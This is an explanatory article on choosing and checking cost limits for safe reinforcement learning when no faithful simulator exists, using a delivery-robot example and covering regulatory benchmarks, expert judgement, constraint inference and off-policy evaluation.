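# Setting Safety Limits for Learning Systems Without a Simulator

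## What does a safety limit restrict, and what would normally check it?

A safety limit is a number that caps how much harm, or how many unwanted events, an automated system may cause while operating. If a machine follows fixed rules, engineers can study them to work out how it will behave. A learning system develops its behaviour from experience, so people often have to set its limit before they know what that behaviour will be.

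Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. One run from start to finish is an episode. Each step gives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, and may also have a cost, a non-negative number that records something unwanted. The cost is often 1 when the unwanted thing happens and 0 otherwise.

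Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements. A rule-based controller now drives them, and in 2% of trips a robot has a contact event, meaning it touches a person, a vehicle or a piece of street furniture. The company has logs of 10,000 trips with 50 decisions each, or 500,000 decisions in total, and about 200 of those trips include a contact event. It wants to replace this controller, the incumbent, with a learned policy that delivers faster. Each trip is an episode, quick delivery earns reward, and a trip has a cost of 1 if it includes a contact event and 0 otherwise. The company needs a limit for the learned policy to stay under and a way to check whether it does.

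### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Write R for the total reward of an episode and C for its total cost. Both vary from one episode to the next, so the model works with their averages, or expectations, E[R] and E[C]:

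> choose the policy π that maximises E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

The number d is the limit.

A designer could instead fold the harm into the reward, as a penalty for each unsafe event. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Someone has to pick the size of the penalty, and no check before training shows which size will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, while one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. A limit comes in units that people can argue about, such as contacts per trip, but someone still has to choose its value. Ray and colleagues described the limit, d, as "a human-selected hyperparameter", and Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks, left the choice to the designer.

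Many training algorithms still use a penalty but adjust it during training. These Lagrangian methods raise the penalty while the measured average cost is above d and lower it when the cost falls below d. The limit affects training only through these measurements, and the trained policy can still exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. On one task, three of the five ended with average costs between 47 and 52.

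### Four kinds of limit

The formula above caps an average. Other kinds of cap are common, so "d = 25" is ambiguous unless the designer says which kind it is.

- A limit on expected total cost: E[C] ≤ d.
- A limit on the probability of a violation: the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step is at most d.
- A per-step limit: the cost at every single step stays at or below d, either on average or without exception.
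- A limit on the worst tail: the average cost of, say, the costliest 10% of episodes is at most d. The technical name for this average is conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

Two hypothetical policies run in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. Policy A has 25 unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B has none in 19 out of 20 episodes and 500 in the other. The unsafe steps are spread evenly across each episode in which they occur.

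| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 100% | 5% |
| Average cost at each step | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 250 |

Both policies have an expected total cost of exactly 25, which is the limit. B does better under a cap on the share of episodes with a violation, A does better under a cap on the tail of the cost distribution, and the two are equal under a cap on the average cost per step. Both would fail a rule that allowed no unsafe steps. Which policy is safer depends on the harm that the cost measures. If it counts moments when a robot drives slightly too fast, B is more worrying because of its one bad episode. If a single unsafe step injures a patient, A is more worrying because it injures someone in every episode.

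Episodes like B's bad one do occur, at least in simulation. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst. On one navigation task, an algorithm's average cost was 19, under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On a box-pushing task, another algorithm averaged 20 overall and 204 in its worst tenth. These figures are rough because each run contributes only ten episodes to the worst-tenth average and most results rest on three training runs. Still, no method reliably kept that average under 25 on any of the navigation tasks, though several did on simulated walking and running tasks.

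Meeting one kind of limit sometimes guarantees another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Capping the expected number at 0.02 per episode therefore caps the violation rate at 2%. A cap of d = 25 guarantees nothing about the violation rate, because a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway. A low violation rate also doesn't guarantee a low expected number, since B has a violation in only 5% of episodes but still averages 25 unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that a suitable expected-cost limit can guarantee a probability limit, although the two are not equivalent. The delivery company avoids this difficulty because it scores each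 trip 0 or 1, so its average cost per trip equals its violation rate.

### The limit, the confidence parameter and the margin

Two other numbers sit close to d, and people easily mistake them for it.

The confidence parameter δ is the accepted probability that a statistical guarantee fails. Suppose the company sets d at 1% of trips and approves the learned policy with a test that has δ = 0.05. The 0.05 describes the reliability of the test, not the rate of contacts. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, collecting fresh data and testing again, a policy with a true contact rate above 1% would pass at most 5% of the time. When the guarantee fails, δ does not indicate how far above 1% the true rate is.

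The safety margin is the distance between d and the stricter number that the designer trains or tests against. If the company trains its policy to stay under 0.8%, the margin is 0.2 percentage points, which leaves room for error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) subtracts a margin from the limit because its algorithm deliberately underestimates costs so that it will explore. In the analysis by Mestres and colleagues, the margin has to cover both sampling error, which shrinks as the number of trial runs grows, and bias in the estimates, which does not. Their guarantee also weakens as training goes on, because the chance of failure adds up over the policy updates. With a failure probability of 0.001 per update, the total chance of failure could reach 5% after 50 updates.

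Some designers build a buffer into the cost itself. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot incurs cost once an obstacle comes within a danger distance, which is larger than the collision distance. The cost therefore records close approaches as well as collisions, so a 1% limit on it is much stricter than a 1% limit on collisions alone.

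Papers use the symbols δ and Δ for different quantities. Liu and colleagues use δ for the confidence parameter and Δ for the margin. Mestres and colleagues use δ for the tolerated probability of leaving the safe region, and δ with a bar over it for confidence. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses δ for the limit on tail cost, and *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) uses Δ for the limit on expected cost. Anyone who copies a value from one paper into another system should check which quantity it refers to.

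### Feasibility and the Slater gap

A limit is feasible if at least one available policy meets it. The Slater gap is the limit d minus the expected cost of the safest policy, so it measures how much room there is. If the safest policy averages a cost of 10 and d is 25, the gap is 15.

The reward lost to a margin depends on the gap. Liu and colleagues show that this loss is at most the margin divided by the gap, times the largest reward an episode can yield. A margin of one tenth of the gap therefore loses at most a tenth of that reward, while a margin as wide as the gap leaves only the safest policies to choose from. A narrow gap also slows learning if the final policy must have no violation. Their bound on the number of episodes then grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the episodes. If the designer tolerates small violations, the bound does not depend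 on the gap.

A useless policy can satisfy feasibility. Kurečka and colleagues remark that an agent that never moves might be safe but does nothing useful. A robot parked in the depot touches nobody, so the company can meet any limit this way. The practical question is whether some policy that still delivers the parcels can stay below d. The incumbent proves that this is possible for a limit of 3%, with a gap of at least one percentage point, but the company has no such proof for a limit of 1%.

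A training run can fail even when the limit is feasible. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace infeasibility to either an insufficiently trained policy or a badly designed constraint. In their emergency-braking example, the policy after 50 training steps drives the car into a state where a violation is inevitable. The problem largely disappears after 10,000 steps, but someone who saw only the earlier policy might well have blamed the constraint.

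### What a simulator would settle, and why there may be none

With a faithful simulator, the designer could settle most of these questions by trial, and crashes would waste only computing time. The designer would pick a provisional d, train a policy in simulation, run it for enough episodes to get reliable statistics, and check the average cost, the tail of the cost distribution and the reward. The designer would then adjust d or the cost function and repeat the process.

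*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) follows a typical version of this recipe. The experimenters first trained an agent with no constraint and used 10 million samples to establish its cost. They then trained a constrained agent at each of three limits, set at 25%, 50% and 75% of that baseline. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows a mistake that such trials expose. Its experimenters applied the same limit, 20, to every task. On a goal-reaching task, three of the four methods still earned returns of about 23 or 24, but on the pushing and button-pressing tasks, returns fell to near zero for all four. This is why researchers normally scale the limit to the difficulty of the task. They can use the simulator to measure how much performance they would lose at each value of d, but not to determine how much harm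 is acceptable.

The recipe does not work on a real pavement. At 50 decisions per trip, 10 million samples would take 200,000 trips, twenty times as many as in the company's entire log, and the robots would make them under a policy that isn't trained to avoid contact.

Ray and colleagues expected that for many problems simulators would be missing or not accurate enough, especially where AI systems interact with people. For example, some pedestrians step aside for a robot and others stand in its way to see what it does, and a simulator would have to predict how they respond to a driving style they have never met. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes it a core assumption that perfect simulators cost too much to build for real-world problems. Even industrial plant with well-understood physics is hard to model. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*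 (2022) describes a purpose-built simulator and acknowledges that the checks of its accuracy were not exhaustive. In commercial buildings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), demand shifts with occupancy and the controller has many chillers to coordinate. A simulator of a robot also becomes less accurate as the robot's wheels wear down or a supplier replaces a sensor.

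An alternative is to learn the simulator from data, but a learned model mispredicts in situations that its data do not cover, and serious accidents are usually rare in the data. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) tested learned models of robot manipulation against a conventional simulator. In a cube-stacking case, the conventional simulator registered failure once the disturbance to the robot's actions reached 0.05. One learned model registered failure only at 0.374, and another only at 1.78, about 36 times the correct value. A violation rate measured inside either model would probably be too low.

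Without a faithful simulator, the company has only partial checks. It can use its log to estimate the incumbent's contact rate to within about 0.3 percentage points either way, if trips are roughly independent. Off-policy evaluation can use the same log to estimate the rate of a policy that has never run. A crude simulator can expose gross failures. A few robots can also try the learned policy under supervision, with the incumbent ready to take over. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes a similar arrangement, with a building's existing rules kept in reserve.

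All of these checks depend on some prior knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that without any, nobody can certify a policy as safe. Its method needs a model of the system, which may come from logged data or an imperfect simulator, and a bound on how wrong that model can be. It also needs at least one policy that stays below d with room to spare under every version of the system that the bound allows. For the delivery robots, the incumbent is the natural candidate, provided that d is comfortably above 2%. The bound is harder to supply because it has to cover situations that don't appear in the log.

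## Where do the numbers come from?

The delivery company knows that its current robots have a contact event in 2% of trips, but it still has to decide what to allow from the learned policy. It could require the same rate, copy a figure from a regulation, consult its engineers or put a price on each contact. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009) allows a railway that plans a significant change to justify the risk by following a code of practice, comparing the change with similar parts of the railway system, or estimating the risk explicitly. Machine-learning researchers also infer limits from examples of acceptable behaviour or take them from benchmarks.

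### The incumbent's measured rate

The company could start by requiring the new system to do no more harm than the old one, which means setting d at 2%. People on the pavement would then face no more contacts per trip than they do now. If the 2% estimate is right, the limit is also feasible, because the old system already meets it.

The European Union takes this approach in Regulation 2022/1426, its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Each manufacturer has to define its own acceptance criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. A footnote gives an example of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on accident data for the buses, coaches, trucks and cars now on EU roads. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would operate for 3.65 million hours a year, so the example permits about one death every 2.7 years.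 Verifying such a low rate on the road takes an enormous mileage. The figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, lists injury rate, collision rate and energy of impact as alternatives in its guidance on the regulation. It also points out that the 10⁻⁷ figure reflects neither how competent, careful drivers perform nor what current technology can achieve. Under the regulation, manufacturers are to consider both where such data exist. An average over all traffic includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system could match it and still drive worse than a sober person who is paying attention.

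Averages also mix easy places with hard ones. In response to a draft of the regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for recent accident data from the area where the vehicle will operate. Such data are hard to get. The Joint Research Centre warns that crash databases record severity in different ways, contain few of the worst events and are difficult to break down by driving conditions. If the delivery company's 2% contact rate combines 1% in the suburbs with 4% in the centre, and the learned policy starts in the suburbs, a limit of 2% would let it double the contact rate there.

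The choice of unit also affects how strict a limit is. A shuttle that averages 15 km/h and a coach that averages 90 km/h could both meet the EU's hourly figure, but that figure permits the shuttle six times as many deaths per kilometre. Limiting a rate also does not limit the total. If faster delivery allows the company to triple its trips, it can stay at 2% and still cause three times as many contacts.

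### Human performance

Regulators of automated driving often hold systems to a higher standard than the average driver. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. In conditions that its detailed rules don't cover, the system must minimise risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

To apply this phrase, engineers have to define the careful driver in terms they can calculate with. UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, publishes the regulation with an annex of guidance on critical traffic scenarios. In that annex, the careful driver is a computer model that reacts and brakes in a specified way. If the model would have avoided a crash, the automated system should avoid it too. The choice of model therefore largely determines how strict the requirement is. A model driver that brakes earlier makes more crashes count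 as avoidable, which tightens the requirement without changing the law's wording.

The newest rules still use a competent human driver as the benchmark but leave more of the calculation to manufacturers. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. These systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer has to argue this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than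 on strict pass/fail criteria.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on how to read the standard. Under the proposal, the careful driver is a general concept, manufacturers explain how they determine it, and no approach is presumed better than the others. Two companies could therefore both claim to match a careful driver while using quite different numbers.

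### Laws and technical standards

Some laws contain exact figures, usually for limits that apply at each moment. Under UN Regulation 157, the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed. The gap is 1.2 seconds at 20 km/h, which gives 6.7 metres, and 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, which gives 26.7 metres.

The EU regulation has a similar rule for vehicles that cut in. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if, at the moment of the cut-in, the time to collision is longer than

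> v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β the strongest braking available, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time it takes to reach full force. For most vehicles the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds to full force. At a closing speed of 50 km/h this comes to 1.41 seconds. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, the assumed braking falls to 2.4 m/s², presumably because anything harder would throw them about, and the result rises to 3.05 seconds. A vehicle with seated, belted passengers must therefore avoid a collision that is two seconds away, while a bus with standing passengers need not.

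Anyone can check the reasoning behind such a figure and recompute it with a different braking force or delay. But the figure settles only half of the designer's problem. A designer can score a cost of 1 at each step where the following distance is too short, but some such steps will occur because sensors misread and other drivers cut in. The law defines the cost but not d, the number of violations to tolerate per trip, unless the designer takes the law to mean zero.

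A designer may also have to divide one limit among several components. The Joint Research Centre describes how this works when a failure requires several faults at once. Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian only if its camera and radar both miss the person, and the limit is one joint miss in a million encounters. If the two sensors fail independently, each may miss one pedestrian in a thousand. But if heavy rain stops both from detecting people, the joint rate could be far above one in a million even though each sensor meets its own limit.

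Outside transport, the law often contains no figure that a developer could use as a safety limit. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. The tier determines which duties apply to a system, but a developer cannot convert "high risk" into a violation rate.

### Expert judgement

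When neither the law nor past data provide a figure, somebody with experience has to propose one. The robotaxi company Waymo has described in unusual detail how it does this. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before deploying a new version of its driving system. They leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on which metrics to use.

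| Criterion | What reviewers measure or count | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard causes against risk targets; share of analyses completed | Depth of the analyses; worst plausible harm |
| Cybersecurity | No rate given | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Requirements that pass their tests | Risk from requirements without a pass |
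| Collision avoidance testing | Scores against a model of an attentive driver | Which reference driver to use |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark | Confidence in the difference; behaviour in particular interactions |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slowing | How the setting should alter the targets |
| Rules of the road | Test scores; violations per mile or success per encounter | What each rule requires; a sample of events |
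| Vulnerable road users | Collision rates and test scores from other criteria | Overall conduct near pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of dangerous scenarios and their outcomes | Whether many such scenarios remain unknown |
| Conservative severity estimates | Share of software bugs resolved | Root cause and worst plausible harm of each bug |
| Risk management | Open issues and the time taken to close them | Likelihood and severity of each risk |
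| Field safety | No rate given | Whether an event calls for suspending the service |

The criterion for predicted collision risk comes closest to a limit in the sense used here. Engineers combine actual collisions with simulations of how near-collisions could have turned out, and calculate a rate for each level of severity. They compare each rate with one for human drivers, adjusted so that both cover similar driving. Collision avoidance testing uses individual scenarios in which another road user causes the conflict. It compares the system with NIEON, Waymo's model of a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Each scenario counts for or against the system depending on whether the system does better or worse than the model, and the passing score varies by scenario group.

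Other targets are stated in words. Waymo's staff, for example, track any risk that remains above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it. They calibrate the risk levels to collision rates, but outsiders can't see those rates.

Three tiers of staff set the targets. An expert who owns a method, such as scenario testing, recommends a target. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the recommendations, and a Safety Board approves them, with or without changes. They do this before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result. The same three tiers then judge the release. The experts report how it performed, the committee drafts a recommendation and the board decides. The board can also restrict how many miles the fleet drives and where.

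No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues think all the risks can't yet be combined into a single total, so reviewers weigh the results together, and no criterion formally outranks the rest. Still, one event has been enough in the past to block a deployment.

This process can account for severe but rare hazards that a collision rate would miss, and the people who write Waymo's safety case are separate from those who run the tests. But they all work for the company that wants to deploy, and nobody outside it can tell whether the targets are strict without seeing them. Waymo acknowledges in *Safe to Deploy* that the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness. Experts in other fields may struggle to state a number at all, as some facility managers did when asked for limits on a cooling system.

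### The money value of harm

A price on harm would give the company a reason to choose one number over another. Suppose, for illustration, that the average contact does €400 of harm, counting injury, damage and distress. Cutting the contact rate from 2% to 1% would then avoid €4 of harm per trip. If the slower driving costs €1.50 per trip, the cut is worthwhile. Going from 1% to 0.5% would avoid another €2 of harm but might add €3 in costs, so the company would stop at d = 1%.

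The argument for weighing costs in this way also appears in work on AI law. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* examines the European Commission's original proposal, which required the remaining risks of a high-risk system to be judged "acceptable". The article calls this approach unworkable and supports amendments that would add reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations. It also favours more stakeholder involvement and more guidance from regulators. Without some estimate of what further risk reduction would cost, a developer has no principled way to decide when the risk is low enough.

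The result depends on prices that nobody knows well. The company's log contains about 200 trips with contact, and it is largely luck whether they include an injury valued at €100,000. One such injury would add €500 to the average, which would more than double the price of a contact and make the cut to 0.5% worthwhile after all.

The calculation also requires knowing how much harm each reduction in delivery time would cause, which a simulator would have measured. Even a favourable total does not settle who should bear that harm, because the people the robots hit may gain nothing from the faster delivery that benefits the company and its customers.

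### Inference from demonstrations and labels

People who cannot state a limit can often recognise acceptable behaviour. Researchers have tried to exploit this by showing an algorithm examples and having it work out the constraint. There is a mathematical obstacle to recovering both the cost and the limit. For any positive number k,

> E[C] ≤ d exactly when E[kC] ≤ kd

The delivery company could score each trip with contact as 1 and set d at 0.02, or score it as 50 and set d at 1. The same policies pass both tests. The examples show only which behaviour is allowed, so no number of examples is enough to distinguish the two versions.

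Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, deal with this by fixing the limit at an arbitrary value and learning only the cost. A soft constraint, in their sense, is a limit on expected total cost. Their algorithm takes the reward as known and alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while the currently estimated cost stays within the fixed limit.
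2. It changes the cost function to make the policies found so far as costly as possible, while the experts' average cost stays within the limit.

The process steadily raises the penalty for behaviour that gets more reward than the experts did but that the experts avoided. In theory it ends with a policy equivalent to the experts', provided only one policy achieves their level of reward. The practical version simplifies the second step and loses that guarantee, although it still converged in the experiments, which included data from real highway driving.

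Fixing the limit is mathematically harmless, but someone who reads that d is 1 on a learned cost can't tell how many contacts that allows. The method also takes the experts' conduct as the standard, so if the company used its present robots as the experts, their 2% contact rate would automatically fall within the limit. A driver who slows down near a school may be following a safety rule or just avoiding a crowd that would cause delay. Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward because the two motives are hard to separate using demonstrations alone.

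Labeling a trip takes less effort than demonstrating one, because a supervisor only has to watch a recording and accept or reject it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns a cost function from similar feedback, but the designer has to know the limit beforehand. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) use neither a cost function nor a limit. They assume that once a trip has become unacceptable, nothing the robot does later can make it acceptable again. Their model gives every step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the trip is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability falls to 0.45, and the second step accounts for most of the drop. Training adjusts the factors until the products agree with the labels.

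The training algorithm then requires the average predicted probability to stay above a chosen level. A probability has a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so multiplying the hidden costs by 50 does not change it. Low and colleagues state that their factors are substitutes that help control the agent, and that the method does not recover the true costs.

A human still has to choose the level. Low and colleagues set the minimum share of acceptable trips at 0.9, so the policy may produce an unacceptable trip one time in ten. (They also call this number d, although theirs is a minimum share and not a maximum cost.) If the delivery company's supervisors rejected exactly the trips with contact, a level of 0.9 would permit five times the present rate of contact.

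The labels also depend on each supervisor's own tolerance. One may accept a light brush against a hedge that another rejects. The main experiments, on twelve simulated tasks, avoided this problem by generating the labels from a known cost and limit that the algorithm couldn't see. Further tests with noisy labels and a small study with people suggest that the method can cope with some disagreement, but they cannot show whose tolerance should count.

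### Benchmark conventions

Research papers often base the limit on the performance of an agent trained without one. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) tested their training algorithm, FOCOPS, on six simulated robots that walk, run or swim. The cost at each step was the robot's speed. For each robot, they trained an unconstrained agent on a million samples, recorded its cost and set the limit at half that amount. In a further experiment, they set limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of the unconstrained agent's cost to check that the algorithm worked at different levels of strictness. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* used the same percentages.

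Setting the limit at half the unconstrained agent's cost makes sense for comparing algorithms, since a limit above that cost might not restrict anything. The resulting limits ranged from about 20 for a humanoid to 152 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. But the choice of half is a convention, and Zhang and colleagues had no evidence that a robot at half speed is safe. They didn't need any, because nobody could get hurt.

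*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used suite of simulated tasks, applies the same idea to the cost itself. Its speed tasks give a cost of 1 for each step at which the robot exceeds a cut-off. According to the suite's documentation page, *Safe Velocity*, the cut-off is half of the maximum speed that an unconstrained agent reached after a million training steps, but another version of the page gives 10 million. Among later papers, *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* repeats the first figure and *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* repeats the second. The discrepancy matters because an agent with ten times the training may well run faster. *V-OCBF* (2025) lists the official cut-offs to four decimal places, such as 0.7402 for a one-legged hopper and 3.2096 for HalfCheetah, even though these values depend on how long the unconstrained agent was trained.

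The experimenters then need a limit on how many steps may exceed the cut-off. In its main comparisons, *Safety-Gymnasium* uses 25 per episode for every task, the same figure that Tetteh and Fleming adopted. How strict this limit is depends on the task. On the humanoid speed task, an unconstrained agent's cost was 38 times the limit, or about 960 steps per episode, so meeting the limit requires a 97% reduction. On a task where a four-legged robot pushes a box, the cost was only 1.3 times the limit, which requires a 24% reduction.

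These conventions have spread to methods meant for people without a simulator. The methods in *V-OCBF* and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) learn from a fixed set of recorded data, much as the delivery company would have to. But both papers test them with Safety-Gymnasium's speed cut-offs, which exist only because someone let an unconstrained agent run as fast as it could in simulation.

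The delivery company can't follow the recipe because it has no simulator, and a trial on real pavements would give it a poor limit anyway. If a policy trained without regard for contact had a contact event in 40% of trips, halving that rate would give a limit of 20%, ten times the rate of the company's current robots.

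## What can logged data say about a policy that has never run?

Suppose the delivery company sets a limit of 1% and trains a policy to meet it. The policy has never driven a robot, so the company has only the log of the incumbent policy's 10,000 trips. Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy, called the behaviour policy, to estimate how another, called the target policy, would perform. Most papers estimate reward, but the same formulas work for cost, with contacts in place of rewards.

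### Importance sampling

Suppose that at a busy crossing, the incumbent policy chooses at random, waiting 80% of the time and going 20% of the time. A contact follows 1% of the waits and 4% of the goes, so the incumbent's contact rate there is 1.6%. The target policy would wait and go equally often, so the log has too many waits and too few goes to represent it. Importance sampling corrects this by counting each wait 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each go 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted contact rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 4% = 2.5%, which is the rate the target policy would cause.

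For a whole trip, the weights multiply. Write b(a|s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) for the same probability under the target policy. A trip with H decisions has the importance weight

> w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/b(a_H|s_H)

and the estimated cost is the average of weight times cost over the n logged trips:

> estimate = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ) / n

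This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many possible logs equals the target policy's true cost. It requires no model of streets or pedestrians. But the company must know how likely the incumbent was to take each logged action, and the incumbent must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. No unrecorded factor can have influenced both the incumbent's choices and the contacts. The streets must also stay as they were when the company collected the log.

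Even when all of this holds, multiplying the ratios can produce very large weights. Suppose that at each of the 50 decisions in a trip, the incumbent takes its usual action with probability 0.8 and the target policy takes the same action with probability 0.96. The ratio is 1.2 for the usual action and 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 for anything else. A trip with only usual actions then has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, even though the two policies seem similar.

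| Unusual actions in the trip | Weight | Expected number among 10,000 trips | Expected share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,100 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 | 1,517 | 1.8 | 27% |
| 2 | 253 | 11 | 28% |
| 3 or more | 42 or less | 9,987 | 32% |

On average, about 13 of the 10,000 trips account for two thirds of the weight. A typical trip has ten unusual actions and a weight of 0.00015, so it barely affects the estimate. If contacts occur in 2% of the 13 heaviest trips, as they do in the log overall, there is a 77% chance that none of the 13 includes one, and the estimate will probably be too low. If a trip with a weight of 1,517 does include a contact, that trip adds 15 percentage points. Neither result would be useful for checking a limit of 1%. For rare costs, many estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

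In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2016) note that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They also describe a step-wise version that reduces the problem by multiplying each cost only by the ratios up to the moment the cost occurs, since later decisions can't have caused it. A contact at the tenth decision then has a weight of at most 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2. This doesn't help much with contacts late in a trip, because the weight can still reach about 1,470 by the fortieth decision.

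### The self-normalised version

Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips:

> estimate = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A contact rate calculated this way always lies between 0% and 100%, so no single trip can push it to an impossible value. The estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows and is often worth accepting. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) tests both versions on policies that rank items for users. With 14 items in the ranking, self-normalising one estimator raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut its total squared error from 315 to 10.6.

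But self-normalising can't add information that the log lacks. If the 13 heaviest trips include no contact, the estimated contact rate will still be far too low. A few episodes can also dominate an estimate that looks precise. In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe learned policies for setting ventilators from the records of 7,281 intensive-care patients. One policy had a high estimated value on 1,457 test patients. They resampled those patients 1,000 times to see how much the estimate varied, and the results looked reassuring, but two patients had 71% of the total weight. Without those two, the spread grew and the lower end of the range dropped.

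### Overlap and deterministic controllers

Importance sampling requires overlap, which means the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take in the same situation. In the examples so far, the incumbent acted with some randomness. A rule-based controller normally has none, so it takes each logged action with probability 1 and every alternative with probability 0.

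Suppose the company's incumbent is deterministic, and the target policy would choose the same action with probability 0.96 at every decision. Every logged trip then has a weight of 0.96⁵⁰, or 0.13. The basic estimate of the contact rate is 0.13 × 2% = 0.26%, well below the 1% limit. But the target policy would match the incumbent throughout only 13% of its trips. In the other 87% it would depart from the incumbent's rules at least once, and the log has no record of what would happen next. The basic estimate effectively counts those trips as free of contact. The self-normalised estimate is 2%, the incumbent's rate, and would stay the same however dangerously the target policy drove after a departure.

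The average weight is one warning sign. With full overlap, it should be close to 1 in a large log, but here it is 0.13. However, an average near 1 does not prove that the log contains the important actions.

Deterministic logs are common. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) deals with online advertising auctions, in which the highest bidder always wins, and cooling plants that run on fixed rules also produce deterministic logs. Researchers have looked for randomness elsewhere. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the variation in what people click on. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases near the boundary between two actions. If a robot stops for pedestrians within 2 metres and otherwise drives on, the company can compare trips in which someone stood at 1.95 metres with trips in which someone stood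 at 2.05. The company can learn from this about distances near 2 metres, but not what would happen if the robot drove on at 1 metre.

An analyst can also discard the situations that lack overlap. This makes the estimate more stable, but as *DOLCE* (2025) points out, the result no longer applies to the whole population. If the company drops every crossing where the new policy would do something unprecedented, it learns the contact rate only at crossings where the policy changes little.

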